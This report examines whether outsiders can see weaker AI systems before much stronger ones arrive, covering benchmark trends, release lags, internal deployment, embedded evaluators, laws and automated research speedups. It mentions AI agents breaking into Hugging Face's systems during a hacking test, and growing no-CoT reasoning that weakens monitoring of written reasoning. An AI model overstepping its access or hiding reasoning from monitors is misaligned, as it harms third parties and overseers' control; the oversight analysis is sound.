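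| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Best at the test's launch | 5% | −2.9 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 20% | −1.4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 32% | −0.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The log-odds rose by between 0.3 and 0.5 a month in each interval, which looks like fast but fairly steady progress through a test with a narrow range of difficulty. The calculation is rough because Epoch AI revised the problems after the first result, and because a single problem can change the log-odds a lot when scores are near 100 percent. However smoothly the underlying ability grew, an assistant that solves nearly all such problems is far more useful to a mathematician than one that fails two thirds of them.

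One recent result looks more like a real jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured the length of task a model can do without first writing out its reasoning. The researchers had used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026, and the British government's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. On the central estimate, the model was more than three years ahead of the forecast.

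The tests were almost too easy for GPT-6 Astra, so the full range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes would have been more than a year early. The general index shows no jump of that size in 2026, but an average over many abilities can rise smoothly while one of them jumps. This ability matters for safety because developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out.

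## Whether weaker AI systems are seen before stronger ones arrive

A weaker AI system provides warning only if somebody examines it before a much stronger one arrives. The weaker system has to exist, someone outside the company has to be able to examine it, and there has to be time to act on what they find. If only the time is missing, outsiders can still use saved weights and test scores to show afterwards that progress was gradual, but it will have surprised them when it happened.

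### How a smooth climb can look like a jump

Suppose a company's models improve in 48 equal steps of ability, and the company releases its best model every four months. The public sees only the steps the models have reached on release dates, while the company's engineers see all 48.

| Steps climbed per month | Time to climb all 48 | Public releases on the way | Steps between releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
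| 1 | 4 years | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 years | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 year | 3 | 16 |
| 12 | 4 months | 1 | 48 |

Progress inside the company is equally smooth in every row. But at 12 steps a month, the public sees one model at the bottom of the climb and the next at the top, so a plot of public test scores would show a large jump.

Any delay between finishing a model and releasing it widens the gap. If the delay is two months, releases are four months apart, and the company climbs one step a month, the public is two steps behind on the day of a release and six steps behind just before the next one. At four steps a month, the public is 8 steps behind on release day and 24 steps behind just before the next release.

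A company could make up for faster progress by releasing models more often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. But safety testing takes time, which limits how short the interval can get.

### The lag between internal use and release

Companies use their best models for their own work before releasing them, a stage researchers call internal deployment. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this stage lasts weeks or months. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

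Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. URIBurner's summary of the findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, reports that none of these models was significantly more capable than the best models companies had publicly documented by 19 May. The public therefore knew about models that were at least roughly as capable within about three months.

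Knowing about a model is less useful than being able to test it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos while it was still unreleased. Anthropic released a safer version in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

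The same report was the first to reveal that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. A limited set of organisations got access on 3 September, so outsiders had nearly four weeks' notice. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) discloses that on 28 August, before any customer could use Astra, the company restarted a large training run for future versions of the model.

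Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short in alignment tests, which measure how well a model acts as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so outsiders can compare GPT-6 with GPT-6.2 but cannot run the version in between.

Some models may never be released outside the company that built them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 interview study, asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One predicted that companies would sell cheaper models trained to imitate the strongest one, partly to keep rivals from training their own imitations of it. Others pointed out that companies want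 the revenue from a release, that employees leak information, and that people in the industry like to boast about their work.

When a developer boasts about an internal model, outsiders learn something about what it can do. On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model found a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem that many computer scientists had believed would always take exponential time. Anthropic published the result the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Outsiders quickly learned that a model with this ability existed, and they could check the algorithm, but they could not test the model on other problems.

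### Abilities that emerge after release

Even people who can use a model may not know what it can do. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem about prime numbers. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. He asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of itself that each worked on part of the problem. It did not prove the hypothesis in those sessions, but it found a new lower bound related to it, so a tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have underrated the model.

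Adding a few words to a prompt can sometimes make a model perform much better. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and his colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and the share that an existing OpenAI model got right rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent, with no change to the model's weights. Users also try things that no tester thought of. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6, which had been out for three weeks, had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison 2026).

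Outside testers get little time to look for such abilities before release. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect the testing periods that developers and testers had disclosed, then spot-checked the results.

| Model | Tester | Time for testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | about 3 weeks |
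| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Apollo Research also had access to Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of the most serious risks. None of the periods in the table is that long, although METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. In the 48-step example, a company climbing 12 steps a month would climb about 11 during a test of 20 business days.

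### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late. In its main example, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking ability. The problem arose long before release, so no check of a final version could have caught it.

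Anthropic has given outsiders the most access. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

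A smaller METR team had been at Anthropic since August to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Over eleven weeks, the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

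*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR estimated scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

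A doubling moves the example company from the first row of the table to the second. The jump between one public release and the next grows from four steps to eight, although the release schedule stays the same.

METR also learned things that Anthropic had not told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

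METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching its conclusion. A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to ask why. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the details could help other developers go faster, and declined to give the committee the full report. She broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

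A companion report describes a clear case of outsiders seeing a stage of AI development too late. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published this on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, they gained about 32 weeks of progress at the old pace during those 16 weeks.

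OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further details.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
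| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run at first |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

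Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The limit on what Transluce can tell the public matters most for early warning. Its staff can study at least one internal-only model, where a new stage of ability would show up first, but they can report publicly only on released models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, so at least someone above the company's managers will see them.

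Voluntary access can also end without anyone knowing. Any of the four companies in METR's early 2026 study could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions, and says its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions. Its report came out nine weeks after the study ended. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* instead recommends continuous access, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

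### Governments and legal duties

Governments can ask to see models before release. According to an October 2026 article in Lawfare, a US executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days in advance. Axios reported that when officials briefed companies in August, it was still unclear how long a review would take and who would have access to the models.

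A right that depends on a release date doesn't help with a model the company never plans to release. Thirty days is also less time than Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its announcement, so a government reviewer might first see such a model weeks after the company began using it.

Some laws do cover developers' internal use of their models. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess whether that use could lead to a catastrophe, and to send the state a summary every quarter. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules. But Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that both laws leave important terms undefined, including what counts as using a model "extensively". Officials get confidential summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law gives them an independent way to check the summaries. Charnock and colleagues add that neither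 SB 53 nor the European code specifies what information companies should disclose about internal models.

Kwon and Casper also point out that an internal system may never have a finished version. A company can keep retraining it and connecting it to other systems, since no customers need it to stay the same. A quarterly summary might therefore describe a system that has already changed a great deal.

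Accident reports arrive sooner, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but a model can become much more capable without causing an accident.

### Rival developers and automated research

Competition makes it harder for one company to hide a stage of AI development for long. If a second company reaches the same level and releases its model, outsiders can examine that model instead. OpenAI and Anthropic published their 3-SAT results in the same month, which shows how close rivals can be. Transformer's weekly briefing *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading ones.

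Open-weight releases help most, because the developer cannot take them back. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 reduced the advantage any American company could gain by holding back a similar model. It also notes that the weights of Kimi K3, a more recent Chinese model, came out eleven days after customers could first use it online. Its developer recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, so many researchers could download the model but not run it themselves.

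If rivals keep pace, a stage can stay hidden for no longer than the leader's lead over the nearest company that releases its models, plus that company's delay in releasing them. With a lead of three months and a delay of one, the limit is four months. In the example, four months covers four steps at the slowest pace and all 48 at the fastest.

Competition also gives companies less time to respond. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios reports that the company dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could be less safe if one company paused while less careful ones went ahead.

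Automated research could shorten the stages. Suppose the first stage lasts six months and each later one lasts half as long as the one before. If people need two months to understand a new system and respond, they have enough time in the first stage and in the second, which lasts three months. The third lasts only six weeks, and it and all later stages fit into three months. If the halving continued for long enough, a precursor would arrive only an hour before its successor, which is Yudkowsky's extreme case.

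METR's evidence supports one doubling of speed at one company, which is much less than this. A single doubling would turn six months into three. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than other research. Faster work also does not speed up progress by the same amount. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, about twice the speed-up that METR found in the models themselves.

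Developers can also choose to slow down. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved security, and held back some larger training runs for longer. White writes in her letter that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Officials would have to measure that speed to enforce a limit. The company that gave METR the data for its estimate has declined to show Parliament most of that data.
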